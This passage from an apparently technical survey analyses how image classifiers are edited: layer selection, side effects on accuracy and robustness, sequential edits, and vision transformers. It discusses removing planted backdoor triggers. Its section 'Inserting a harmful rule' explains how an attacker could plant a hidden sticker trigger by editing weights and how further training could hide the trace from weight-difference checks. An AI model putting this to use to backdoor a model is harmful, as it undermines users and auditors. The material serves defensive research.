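The comparison doesn't show why early edits do badly. Edits have to meet the same limit on lost accuracy as in the main benchmark, so an early edit could do badly because it barely helps with snow, or because it helps but also changes clouds and white paint too much to meet the limit. The researchers had already dropped the earliest layers after both methods performed worse there in initial experiments. For VGG networks they normally tried only layers 8, 10, 11 and 12.

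The trend is also an average over many tasks, so the last layer may not be the best for every task. In the main benchmark, the researchers chose the layer separately for each concept-texture pair.

### Is one layer best for every network?

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues argue against always editing the same layer. They edited eight layers of ResNet-18 networks one at a time and measured how much each edit reduced the network's false confidence. The best layer to edit differed between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and between planted triggers and misleading logos.

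They support this with a short calculation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and the altered picture. A small edit of size $\eta$ at layer $l$ changes it to approximately

$$\Delta - \eta\,G_l,$$

where $G_l$ measures how quickly an edit at that layer closes the gap. Since $G_l$ varies from layer to layer, no layer chosen in advance is certain to have the largest value. That is correct, but a fixed layer could still come very close to the best one every time, so the argument depends on the measurements.

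Each combination of dataset and fault had its own trained network, so those measurements show that the best layer differs between networks, but not that a single network needs different layers for different faults. One could test the second claim by planting two cues in the same network and editing each at every layer.

### Scoring the layers

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues choose a layer without trying them all by computing a score from one pair of images, the altered $\tilde{x}$ and the clean $x$. Let $z$ be the network's output and $h^l_i$ the $i$-th feature of layer $l$.

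1. Blend the altered picture gradually into the clean one, with $\hat{x}_\alpha = \tilde{x} + \alpha(x - \tilde{x})$ and $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1.
2. Credit each feature with part of the change in the output. Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, multiplies the feature's total change by the average effect of that feature along the way:

$$M^l_i = \left(h^l_i(x) - h^l_i(\tilde{x})\right)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z(\hat{x}_\alpha)}{\partial h^l_i}\,d\alpha$$

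3. Compare the layers on a common scale, using the property that the attributions in each layer add up to the same total, $\sum_i M^l_i = z(x) - z(\tilde{x})$.
4. Combine the attributions with the direction of the edit at that layer, $d_l = C^{-1}k_*$, to get the score $\|M^l d_l^\top\|_F$, where the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries.
5. Edit the layer with the highest score.

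The property in step 3 holds exactly for the picture's pixels, but not in general for the features inside the network. The formula assumes that each feature changes at a constant rate during the blending. Suppose a network has one input $x$, one feature $h = x^2$ and the output $z = h^2$. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1, but the formula assigns the feature only $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = 2/3$. In a residual network, the totals can also differ if one measures the features before the skip connection rejoins the layer, because part of the change then bypasses them.

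Equal totals couldn't rank the layers anyway, so the ranking has to come from step 4. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues describe this step as a projection onto the edit's direction. As written, though, it multiplies a column by a row, and the size of the result is simply

$$\|M^l d_l^\top\|_F = \|M^l\|\,\|d_l\|.$$

The score does not depend on the angle between the attributions and the direction. A layer scores high if a few of its features account for most of the change. Attributions that sum to 1 give $\|M^l\| = 1$ if they are all on one feature, but only 0.1 if they are spread evenly over 100. The score also depends on the scale of the keys. Doubling all the keys that enter a layer and halving its weights leaves every prediction the same but halves $d_l$ and the score. The supplement gives a different formula, which multiplies the attributions by $C^{-1/2}$, but it has the same problem with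 scale.

The score nevertheless worked fairly well in tests on twelve networks. The researchers edited each layer of each network separately to find the best one. The score picked that layer in four of five ResNet-18 networks, four of five ResNet-34 networks and one of two EfficientNet-B4 networks. These architectures had 8, 16 and 12 layers to choose from, respectively, so random choices would have been right about once in twelve networks.

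An engineer may not need the score for a network of this size. The 2021 edits took a little over a minute each, so trying all eight layers of a ResNet-18 at that speed would take about ten minutes. Judging the results is harder because it requires images that contain the concept and were not used in the edit.

### What the chosen layer gains and costs

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues use the score in a loop. In each round, they score all the layers, edit the highest-scoring one for a set number of steps, and measure overall accuracy and the remaining gap between the two pictures. They keep the edit only if the loss of accuracy is within a set limit, and they stop when the gap is small enough. For planted triggers, the limit was 3 percentage points and the target gap was 0.1%.

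Scoring again in each round makes sense because each edit changes the network. It also means the finished network can have rank-one changes in several layers. The published pseudocode measures each round's loss against the previous round's network instead of the original, so small losses could add up to more than the budget. The losses reported for the edits below all stayed under 3 points.

The table compares this loop with edits restricted to the last layer. The Firefox and phoenix logos served as triggers in separate networks.

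| Data and trigger | Network | Cleaned pictures | Trigger's success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Firefox | Original | – | 99.94% | 93.67% |
| | Last layer edited | 1 | 2.57% | 92.93% |
| | Chosen layer edited | 1 | 1.34% | 93.65% |
| | Chosen layer edited | 20 | 0.26% | 93.61% |
| ImageNet, Firefox | Original | – | 87.24% | 69.05% |
| | Last layer edited | 1 | 3.01% | 67.87% |
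| | Chosen layer edited | 1 | 1.61% | 66.77% |
| | Chosen layer edited | 20 | 0.12% | 68.84% |
| CIFAR-10, phoenix | Original | – | 99.79% | 94.01% |
| | Last layer edited | 1 | 4.49% | 93.32% |
| | Chosen layer edited | 1 | 0.65% | 93.37% |
| ImageNet, phoenix | Original | – | 78.24% | 68.95% |
| | Last layer edited | 1 | 15.24% | 66.06% |
| | Chosen layer edited | 1 | 6.15% | 66.74% |

With one cleaned picture, choosing the layer always made the trigger less successful. For the Firefox logo on ImageNet, however, it also nearly doubled the loss of overall accuracy, from 1.18 to 2.28 points. That means 550 more mistakes on the standard test set, while stopping 14 more attacks in every thousand. If an attack and an ordinary mistake count equally, the chosen-layer edit is better only when more than about 44% of all pictures carry the trigger. An attack can do much more harm than an ordinary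 mistake, so some users would accept the extra mistakes even if the trigger were much rarer.

In the other three comparisons, the chosen-layer edit was better on both measures, so the drawback doesn't always arise. Using 20 cleaned pictures also removed most of the drawback, but the researchers give no last-layer results for 20 pictures, so the benefit of choosing the layer is unknown in that case.

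Compared with editing the last layer alone, choosing the layer made the largest difference for the phoenix logo on ImageNet. In most cases, editing the last layer already achieved nearly all of the intended change, and choosing the layer achieved part of the rest. This further improvement may come from the loop spreading its changes over several layers rather than from finding the right one. Running the same loop with randomly chosen layers would separate the two effects, but the researchers report no such control.

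### Learning where to edit a vision transformer

A vision transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different patches of the image, and feedforward layers, which process each patch separately. Yang, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned groups of three consecutive layers of either kind in a network with twelve of each. They used 100 photographs of volleyballs that the network had labelled "basketball". Editing feedforward layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting the predictions for other volleyballs and preserving unrelated predictions. Editing attention layers disturbed unrelated predictions more. Their rank-one baseline edited the last feedforward layer, which is outside the best group, and this may partly explain its poor results.

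Within the best three layers, they train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to select the weights to change. This training needs no real mistakes:

1. Paste a small patch from an unrelated picture onto an ordinary photograph, which shifts the classifier's predicted probabilities.
2. Let the hypernetwork propose a mask, a list of the weights that may change.
3. Fine-tune only those weights to restore the probabilities for the original photograph.
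4. Adjust the hypernetwork so that its masks make this repair succeed with as few weights as possible.

The pasted patch plays much the same role here as snow in an exemplar. When the classifier later makes a real mistake, the hypernetwork computes a mask from that one picture, and fine-tuning with the correct label changes the weights the mask selects. In a check on six pictures, the masks overlapped strongly between pictures with the same kind of mistake and much less between pictures with different kinds.

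The comparison with random masks of the same size is more informative. Random masks performed clearly worse only when the edit changed less than 1.65% of the network's weights. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments that remove hazardous knowledge from language models. Changing carefully located parts generally worked better than changing the same number of random ones, but the advantage shrank as the number grew, because a large random selection is likely to include some relevant parts. Careful selection therefore matters most for edits that change few weights. These thresholds don't carry over to rank-one edits, which can change every weight in a layer but only in a very restricted way.

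### Does locating a behaviour show where to edit it?

It seems natural to find where a network stores a rule and edit it there. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on language models, using causal tracing. They give the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and add noise to the features for "Paris" so that the model no longer predicts the right answer. Then they take one group of layers' features from a run without noise and copy them into the noisy run. If the right answer becomes likely again, those layers carry the fact. Meng and colleagues used this method to choose the layers for their rank-one edits.

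In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the edits work better at the layers where tracing finds the fact. They traced 652 facts in the language model GPT-J and tried to replace each one at several layers. At layer 6, where the rank-one edit is usually made, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

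The 94.7% is weaker evidence that the layer matters than it sounds, because edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation must therefore lie between the last layer and all the others. Success rates this high also leave little variation for tracing to explain, but Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and with four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

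They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. This is plausible because each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running sum. Residual networks have the same structure, so a successful edit to one may not show where it stores a rule either.

Wang and Veitch (2025) give a more direct demonstration in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They tried to make a language model answer truthfully by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention layers. When they optimised the change, 16 random heads often worked as well as the 16 that seemed to represent truthfulness. They then tried 24 heads one at a time, and five were each as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. Similarly, if editing a chosen layer works, that shows the layer is a good place to intervene,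 but not that it is "responsible" for the fault, the word Yang, Akhtar and colleagues use.

If the aim is only to find a layer where edits work well, one layer may serve for most edits to a given model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared the best single layer for a whole set of facts with the best layer for each fact. For GPT-2 XL on one set of questions, the average success was 0.9993 with the single layer and 1.0000 with individual layers. The largest gap it discusses was for Gemma3-12B on another set, with 0.8538 against 0.9296. The good layers differed between models but were largely the same across datasets. This fits the results for image classifiers, where each combination of dataset and fault also had a different network. An engineer who plans many edits to one classifier could use a few trial edits to find its best layer, then reuse that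 layer.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted facts through known sets of weights, so they knew where each one was. Their localisation score identified the right weights almost perfectly (0.981, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Yet the storage location was the better place to remove the fact in only 17 of 36 cases. They therefore rank groups of weights by the predicted effect of the actual update, including its side effects, and sometimes revise the selection partway through. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) gives a reason to revise it, since in its experiments the parts of a model behind attention-based skills shifted considerably during further training. But in one set of twelve comparisons by Qian and colleagues, revising helped six times and made no difference six times, with a median gain of just 0.0025. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues don't compare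 their repeated scoring with a single choice at the start, so its benefit for classifiers is unclear.

The storage location may matter more when a change has to last. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to store personal details of invented people in known, randomly selected weights. Existing removal methods mostly missed those weights, and although the models stopped giving the details, attacks could bring them back. A simple method that changed the right weights removed the details and withstood such attacks much better. Similarly, in a classifier with a planted trigger, an edit to a convenient layer might only override the trigger, and later training could restore it. One could check by training the edited network further on ordinary pictures and then measuring the trigger's success rate again.

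## What else changes when a rule is rewritten?

Whichever layer an engineer chooses, the snow edit also changes the layer's output for things that aren't snow, even when it works as intended. Every key receives a share of the edit equal to its overlap factor, and few of these factors are exactly zero in a real layer. The same formula can help engineers decide where to look for these side effects.

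A changed output matters most when it changes the label. Let $m$ be an image's margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other. Let $\omega_p$ be the overlap factor of the key at location $p$, let $\delta = v_* - W_0k_*$ be the change in the output for the snow key itself, and let $g_p$ be the gradient of the margin with respect to the layer's output at $p$. For a small edit, the new margin is roughly

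$$m' \approx m + \sum_p \omega_p\,(g_p\cdot\delta),$$

and the network mislabels the image if $m'$ is negative. The images most at risk are those in which a large area resembles snow, the network uses that area as evidence for the right label, and the margin was narrow to begin with. Skis on a white slope can meet all of these conditions, and a gull against bright cloud might too. A cat on a dark sofa probably meets none of them. Pictures of ordinary road could change as well, because the overlap factor of road can be negative, as it was in the two-feature example.

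### The 246 test images with snow

In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, the researchers checked how the snow edit affected the most obvious candidates for side effects, images that contain snow. They used a segmentation model to find 246 such images among the 50,000 in the ImageNet test set. The VGG16 labeled 227 of them correctly before the edit (92.27%) and 224 after it (91.05%). The researchers conclude that the edit doesn't harm such images disproportionately.

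Three images are too few to support that conclusion. If an edit reduced accuracy by 0.25 percentage points, the benchmark's limit, and harmed all images equally, these 246 images would lose about 0.6 correct labels. The actual loss was five times as large, which is some evidence for the extra harm that the formula predicts, although chance could also explain it. Even if the edit spoiled exactly three labels and corrected none, the 95% confidence interval for the share of snowy images it spoils runs from about 0.25% to 3.5%. Some of the keys in $C$ also came from these 246 images, which favours the edit.

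Before the edit, this VGG16 labels 73.70% of all test images correctly, but 92.27% of those with snow. The classes that appear in snow may be easy ones, but the gap would also appear if snow were good evidence for those labels. In that case, turning snow into road should destroy some of that evidence. The network may have had enough other evidence, such as the shape of a snowmobile, to label the images correctly anyway. Or the edit may have turned snow into road only partly, in which case a stronger edit would correct the labels of more cars but also cause more errors on skis.

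Santurkar and colleagues give no results by class, so the check doesn't show what happened to classes that need snow. If all three lost images showed skis, accuracy on that class fell by 6 percentage points. The check also leaves out ordinary roads and things that only resemble snow, such as cloud, sand and white fur. In their benchmark, the researchers counted a concept as present if it covered at least 100 of an image's 50,176 pixels. If they used the same rule here, some of the 246 images may show only a thin strip of snow, which gives the edit little to change. A better test would use a few hundred new photographs of skis, dog sleds and snowmobiles, and as many of white things without snow.

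### What total accuracy hides

The benchmark's limit allows an edit to cause 125 additional mistakes on ImageNet, which has 50 test images per class. A VGG16 labels only about 37 of those 50 correctly in an average class, so an edit could make it mislabel every image in three such classes and stay within the limit. Yang and colleagues, who removed planted triggers and logos, also judged side effects by overall accuracy. They allowed a drop of 7 points for logos, which on the standard ImageNet test set would be as many additional mistakes as there are images in 70 classes.

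Their own results show that an engineer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the near-total loss of a class. They compared their edits with P-ClArC, an older method that suppresses part of the features. On ImageNet, P-ClArC lowered accuracy on tench, the fish class they had marked with a logo, from 81.25% to 8.32%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.2 points, from 69.04% to 66.84%, and tench accounts for 0.07 of those points because it is one of a thousand classes.

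An edit can also improve accuracy on one class while reducing it on others. When Yang and colleagues edited the last layer of their CIFAR-10 network using one cleaned picture, accuracy on airplanes without the logo rose from 94.42% to 96.65%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.00% to 93.19%. If those airplanes are typical of their class, accuracy on the other nine classes fell by about 1.15 percentage points on average. The most likely reason is that the edited network labels more pictures of all kinds "airplane". Fine-tuning on the "iPod" example caused a similar shift towards its training label.

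More generally, accuracy is a net figure. Suppose an edit spoils $b$ correct labels among $N$ images, corrects $g$ wrong ones, and replaces $s$ wrong labels with other wrong labels. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{g-b}{N}, \qquad \text{share of labels changed} = \frac{b+g+s}{N}.$$

An edit that makes 625 correct labels wrong and fixes 500 others has the same net loss of 125 correct labels as an edit that makes 125 wrong and fixes none, but it changes at least nine times as many labels. The VGG16 mislabels about 13,150 of the test images, and an edit could give every one of them a different wrong label without changing the accuracy. The locality criterion requires unchanged outputs, so the second formula measures it better. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which snow replaces grass, and their examples include altered pictures that the network labelled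 correctly until the edit. Some newer work counts such changes directly. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), for example, measures the side effect of relabelling a concept as the share of other images whose prediction flips.

A table of accuracy by class takes little effort and reveals more. *SALVE* contains an instructive case, an edit to a ResNet-18 that Flovik had fine-tuned on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. He trained a second network to describe the classifier's late features as combinations of a few patterns, and one of these patterns responded to towers. To suppress it, he shrank the weights $w_{ij}$ from feature $j$ to class $i$ in the last layer:

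$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\cdot\max(0,\ 1-\alpha|c_j|),$$

where $c_j$ measures how strongly the tower pattern contributes to feature $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The network became worse at recognising petrol pumps, some of which are old and shaped like columns. Churches hardly suffered, probably because the network could still use their windows and steeples. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly. When Flovik strengthened the pattern instead, petrol pumps gained and chain saws lost.

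The formula explains the surprising result for chain saws. The edit shrinks negative weights as well as positive ones, so it helps a class for which towers had been negative evidence. Few people would think to test chain saws after an edit to towers, and the chain saws' gain offsets part of the petrol pumps' loss in the total.

An edit can also shrink the margin between the correct class's score and the next highest score without changing accuracy. As Flovik suppressed the main pattern for churches more and more, accuracy on churches barely changed at first and then dropped sharply. The church scores must have been falling all along, but the predicted label changes only when another class scores higher. Accuracy on clean test images may therefore not drop even when little margin is left.

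### Testing edited networks on corrupted images and drawings

Blur, noise and fog push many images towards the point where their labels change, so testing on them can reveal lost margin that doesn't show up on ordinary photographs. Brown and colleagues ran such tests on edited versions of a VGG16 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet, and a large CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They edited the first two networks using the restyled pictures and snowy vehicles from the 2021 work. They adapted CLIP to three tasks on which it does poorly: reading handwritten digits, reading house numbers and estimating distances in street scenes.

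To test the results, they used ImageNet pictures with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, along with paintings and drawings of ImageNet objects. They took two measurements. Let $D$ be a set of ordinary test images and $\tilde{D}$ the corrupted version of the set, with subscripts for the original task (all ImageNet classes) and the edited one (such as vehicles on snow). Then

$$P_{\text{original}} = \text{Acc}(f_{\text{edited}}, \tilde{D}_{\text{original}}) - \text{Acc}(f_{\text{unedited}}, \tilde{D}_{\text{original}}),$$

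$$P_{\text{edit}} = \text{Acc}(f_{\text{edited}}, \tilde{D}_{\text{edit}}) - \text{Acc}(f_{\text{edited}}, D_{\text{edit}}).$$

After a snow edit, for instance, $P_{\text{original}}$ measures whether the network has got worse at recognising blurred dogs, and $P_{\text{edit}}$ measures how much of its accuracy on snowy vehicles the network loses when the pictures are also blurry. For both, a negative value means a loss.

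Both values were negative for the edits tested. Rewriting did the least damage of the methods compared. On a VGG16 edited with restyled pictures, at every strength of corruption, rewriting reduced accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images less than training the same layer freely to match the same features. Under corruption, it also kept more of its effect on the edited task than two methods that train many layers, one by matching features and the other by using labels.

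Only $P_{\text{original}}$ compares the edited network with the unedited one. A negative $P_{\text{edit}}$ doesn't show that editing made anything worse, because almost any classifier loses accuracy when its pictures are blurred. If an edited network falls from 70% to 50% on blurred snowy vehicles, the unedited one may have fallen just as far. $P_{\text{edit}}$ is still useful for ranking methods, as above. Part of the loss measured by $P_{\text{original}}$ may be the ordinary drop in accuracy on clean images, which also appears on corrupted copies. Subtracting the change on clean images from $P_{\text{original}}$ would isolate the loss of robustness.

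Brown and colleagues also kept whichever weights did best on the edited task. Santurkar and colleagues capped the loss of accuracy, so the damage in their benchmark was probably smaller. Two flaws in the 2023 experiments matter little for the main finding. The exemplars came from the ImageNet images whose corrupted copies formed the test set, but the overlap was 0.215% of that set on average and 1.04% at most. The key statistics were also computed with the average key mistakenly subtracted. This should have made rewriting disturb unrelated features more, but rewriting still did less damage than training the layer freely.

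The choice of layer also mattered, because edits at different layers could correct similar numbers of errors but differ clearly in robustness. In CLIP, early layers were better for learning house numbers, while a later layer gave the best results for distances. This agrees with the evidence that no depth suits every task. It is also another reason to compare layers on corrupted images as well as clean ones, since accuracy on clean images may not show the difference.

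### What two simpler methods reveal about rewriting

The direct low-rank edit of Brown and colleagues, which learns its direction instead of deriving it, also has an overlap factor. With rank one, $U$ and $V$ in their matrix $UV^\top$ are single columns, and the change in the output for a key $k$ is

$$UV^\top k = (UV^\top k_*)\cdot\frac{V^\top k}{V^\top k_*},$$

so the factor has the same form as before, with $V$ in place of $C^{-1}k_*$. Nothing in the training keeps this factor small for ordinary keys, because the error being minimised involves only the exemplars. Doing without the key statistics does save work in layers with thousands of features.

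In their version, the low-rank matrix acts only on the centre of the three-by-three window. The last convolutional layer of a VGG16 has 2,359,296 weights, but a rank-one edit of this kind has only $512 + 512 = 1{,}024$ parameters. Having so few parameters makes it hard to memorise the exemplars, which helps explain why the simple method corrected many errors.

The edit itself, however, was less robust with the learned direction than with the other methods, in both the VGG16 and the vision transformer. The derived direction may therefore have a benefit that doesn't show up on clean test images. One possible reason is that a freely trained $V$ can rely on any feature that distinguishes the altered pictures, including fine texture that blur erases. The direction $C^{-1}k_*$ draws on everything in the snow key that is unusual among ordinary keys, so losing one feature should matter less. The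 researchers didn't test this explanation, but one could do so by comparing the two directions on individual corruptions. If the explanation is right, blur should hurt the learned direction more than a change in brightness does.

Their second method trains a single layer without any limit on rank and then goes only part of the way from the old weights $W_0$ to the new ones $W_1$:

$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

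Applying single-layer interpolation to a rank-one edit gives $W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha\Lambda d^\top$, which only weakens the edit. In a linear layer, the wanted and unwanted changes all shrink by the same factor, and the overlap factors stay the same. Weakening the edit can still help because labels don't change in proportion to the features.

Suppose a full edit raises the margin of a snowy school bus by 4 and lowers the margin of a gull against cloud by 1.2, where the gull has an overlap factor of 0.3. If the later layers respond linearly, the margins are as follows.

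| Picture | Margin before the edit | At $\alpha = 0.6$ | After the full edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus in snow | −2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Gull against cloud | 1.0 | 0.28 | −0.2 |

At 60% strength, the network labels both pictures correctly. The full edit makes it more confident about the bus but causes it to mislabel the gull. Across many pictures, this trade-off forms a curve, and the curves that Brown and colleagues plotted for snowy vehicles were roughly concave. Halfway along such a curve, the network does better than it would on a straight line between the two ends, so a partial edit can be a good compromise.

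The gull has lost most of its margin at $\alpha = 0.6$, though, so a little fog could now cause the classifier to mislabel it. In the experiments with CLIP, accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images generally fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose. An engineer who chooses $\alpha$ by accuracy on clean images will therefore tend to set it too high for bad weather or a dirty lens.

Interpolation also allows a fairer comparison between methods. An edit that barely works does little harm, so side effects should be compared at equal success, which varying $\alpha$ makes possible. Training all of CLIP's layers gave the better combination of new and old accuracy on digits and house numbers, but training one late layer did better on distances. On corrupted images, training some single layers beat full training in all three tasks, though for digits and house numbers only close to the full edit. Training other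 single layers did worse. The researchers conclude that limiting how much a model can change tends to protect robustness but can't be the only factor.

This supports the rank restriction in rewriting only indirectly, because the CLIP tasks used ordinary fine-tuning with labels and none replaced one concept with another. The smooth trade-off isn't guaranteed either. If only the last layer changes and the loss is a convex function of its weights, the loss on the new task can't rise as the weights move in a straight line to its minimum. That proof doesn't apply to earlier layers. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which the pattern broke down when training moved the weights a long way, as the optimiser Adam often did. Santurkar and colleagues used Adam for their edits, so anyone who weakens one of those edits should test it at several strengths instead of assuming a smooth curve.

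### Neighbouring concepts in vision-language models

Recent measurements on larger models support the prediction that an edit does the most harm on inputs resembling the edited one. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) corrects answers about medical images in models that combine an image network with a language model. One of its methods, LoRA, trains low-rank changes in many layers without using key statistics, much like the direct low-rank edit above. Another, BalancEdit, stores edited weights separately and applies them only to inputs close to an earlier correction.

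After each model had received a sequence of edits, the researchers measured the share of previously correct answers that were still correct. They asked different questions about the edited image and the same question about unrelated images. A perfect score in the table is 1.

| Model | Method | Requested corrections made | Same image, other questions | Same question, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
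| LLaVA-Med | LoRA | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| | BalancEdit | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| BioMed-Qwen | LoRA | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| | BalancEdit | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Huatuo 7B | LoRA | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| | BalancEdit | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Huatuo 34B | LoRA | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| | BalancEdit | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

With LoRA, the models lost around nine in ten of their correct answers to other questions about the edited image, but only about a third to a half of those about unrelated images, so testing only unrelated images would understate the damage. BalancEdit preserved far more answers about the edited image but did worse than LoRA on unrelated images in all four models. This doesn't fit the researchers' summary that methods with a separate memory protect unrelated behaviour.

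Zhu and colleagues trace the damage to features that lie close together. Pairs of medical images and texts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, even across different parts of the body. When they edited only brain and lung cases with LoRA, the features for abdomen and heart moved too. This is unsurprising given the algebra in the earlier sections. For keys of equal length, an edit along $k_*$ itself gives another key an overlap factor equal to their cosine, so at the average cosine of 0.8, the other key would receive 80% of the change. The term $C^{-1}$ counteracts this. In the ideal case, where no stored key is a weighted sum of the others, it brings every other stored key's factor to zero, even if the keys are very similar.

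Medical models answer questions in free text, so these scores don't transfer to a VGG16. But side effects seem to grow in classifiers too when concepts share features. Flovik found larger side effects on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, than on ten distinct classes. The rank-one baseline removed one of the ten classes and left the others almost intact, but this test was easy because the classes were as different as a church and a golf ball.

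### One edit after another

An engineer who has repaired snow may later want to repair fog, sand and wet leaves. After $n$ rank-one edits to the same layer, the weights are

$$W_n = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Lambda_i d_i^\top.$$

If the edits are unrelated and of similar size, the layer's distance from its original weights grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of edits, so 100 edits move it about ten times as far as one. The distance grows faster if the edits change the weights in similar directions. Each new edit also applies part of its change to the layer's outputs for the keys of earlier edits.

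The two-feature layer stored snow $(1,0)$, road $(0,1)$ and a third key $(1,1)$, and the first edit gave snow the value of road. Suppose the engineer then edits the third key with the same $C$. Snow's overlap factor is 1/2, so snow receives half of the new change and no longer produces the value from the first edit. To protect the first edit, the engineer can add 100 copies of the snow key to the statistics. Snow's factor then falls to 1/102, but road's rises from 1/2 to 101/102. A real layer has more dimensions, but each protected key still leaves less freedom for later edits.

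Long sequences of rank-one edits have seriously damaged language models. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes a test of up to 2,000 such edits on GPT2-XL. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise which layer of the unedited model a set of features came from. After 2,000 edits, the classifier mistook features from a later layer for features from an earlier one, so the later layers were receiving inputs unlike any in their training.

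Vision-language models can fail much sooner. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply after 50 edits with every method. After 250 edits, it was nearly zero in both versions of Qwen3-VL for two methods that repeatedly fine-tune the last language layer. For methods that change the weights, the most recent quarter of the edits worked considerably better than the earliest quarter, so the early corrections were being lost. WISE, another method, did about equally badly on old and new edits, which suggests that the edits interfered with one another instead.

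In the same experiments, two methods appeared stable over long sequences of edits only because they left unrelated answers unchanged, even as their success at making the requested corrections declined. An edit that does nothing has no side effects, so a score that averages success with locality can make a failing method look dependable.

Repeated editing doesn't have to end this way. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that two newer methods for language models, StableEdit and UltraEdit, kept the features of 1,000 unrelated prompts close to their original positions. The numerical stability of the whitening step in such methods increased over the early edits and then levelled off. *ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving the weights unchanged. It stores a person's explanation of each mistake and adds the relevant explanations to later questions. This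 suits a model that reads text, but a VGG16 can't take an explanation as input.

For a classifier, the algebra suggests two possible precautions: recomputing $C$ with the earlier edited keys included, or fitting all the known repairs at once. After each edit, it also makes sense to repeat the tests for all earlier edits and to compare the edited network with the original, not only with the previous version.

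### Inserting a harmful rule

Anyone who can change a layer's weights can use the same procedure to do harm. An attacker could map a picture containing a small sticker to another object's features, so that the sticker changes the label wherever it appears. Santurkar and colleagues warn that direct editing could make it easier to manipulate how a model treats a particular group of people, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods could insert hidden triggers.

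Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect a planted trigger. Yang and colleagues planted one in an ImageNet network by altering 0.1% of its training pictures. The trigger worked 87% of the time, yet the network's overall accuracy was 69.05%, compared with 69.04% for their network without that trigger, which was trained with logos on its tench pictures. Unlike poisoned training data, a rank-one edit leaves a recognisable trace. Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones gives zero everywhere except in one layer, where the difference has rank one. Anyone with a trusted copy of the network can run this comparison in seconds, but an attacker can obscure the trace by training the whole network a little further.

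## Can the same correction be made by shifting features in a vision transformer?

Most of the evidence for rewriting comes from convolutional networks, but many newer classifiers are vision transformers. ViT-B/16, a common one, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and represents each patch by a token, a list of 768 numbers. It also adds a class token, which doesn't belong to any patch. Twelve blocks of attention and feedforward layers then update the tokens, and the network predicts the image's class from the class token alone. ViT-B/32 works the same way with larger patches, and ViT-L/14 is a bigger network with smaller patches.

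The 2021 edit pairs the key at one location with the value at the same location. This works in a convolutional network because the features at a location come mainly from the surrounding part of the image. In a transformer, attention can pass information between any two patches from the first block onwards, so the token for a car door may contain information about the snow. The class token also has no location.

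The feedforward layers, where engineers usually make rank-one edits in transformers, may also have little direct influence on the label. *Pruning by Block Benefit* (2025) reports that they contribute almost nothing to how well the class token separates classes, although they do shape the patch tokens. *Model Editing for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2025) also finds that predictions depend more on the attention layers. But Yang and colleagues found that editing attention layers disturbs unrelated predictions more, so the most influential layers aren't the safest to edit. Huang and colleagues therefore remove the features of only a few attention heads and also learn an adjustment that protects other predictions.

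A simpler option is to leave the earlier layers alone and correct the class token just before the network computes its scores.

### From average features to a snow direction

In *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, Jaeik Kim and Jaeyoung Do (2025) start from the average features of a class. Let $\bar h_c$ be the average of the features that enter the last layer of the trained network, taken over pictures of class $c$, and let $\bar h^0_c$ be the same average in the network before training. The class vector is the difference:

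$$\kappa_c = \bar h_c - \bar h^0_c$$

Snowy school buses can have a class vector too. Subtracting the vector for ordinary school buses from it should cancel the bus and leave the snow, which gives the shift

$$s = \lambda\,(\kappa_{\text{snowy bus}} - \kappa_{\text{bus}}).$$

A negative $\lambda$ removes snow from the features, and a positive one adds more. Kim and Do use $\lambda = -1$ for snow.

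In the snow test, the network "before training" has its initial weights and has learned nothing about buses or snow, so its average features for snowy and ordinary buses probably differ little. If so, these averages nearly cancel, and the shift is roughly the trained network's average features for ordinary buses minus its average features for snowy ones. Adding this shift to the features of snowy buses moves their average close to that of ordinary buses but preserves the differences between individual pictures.

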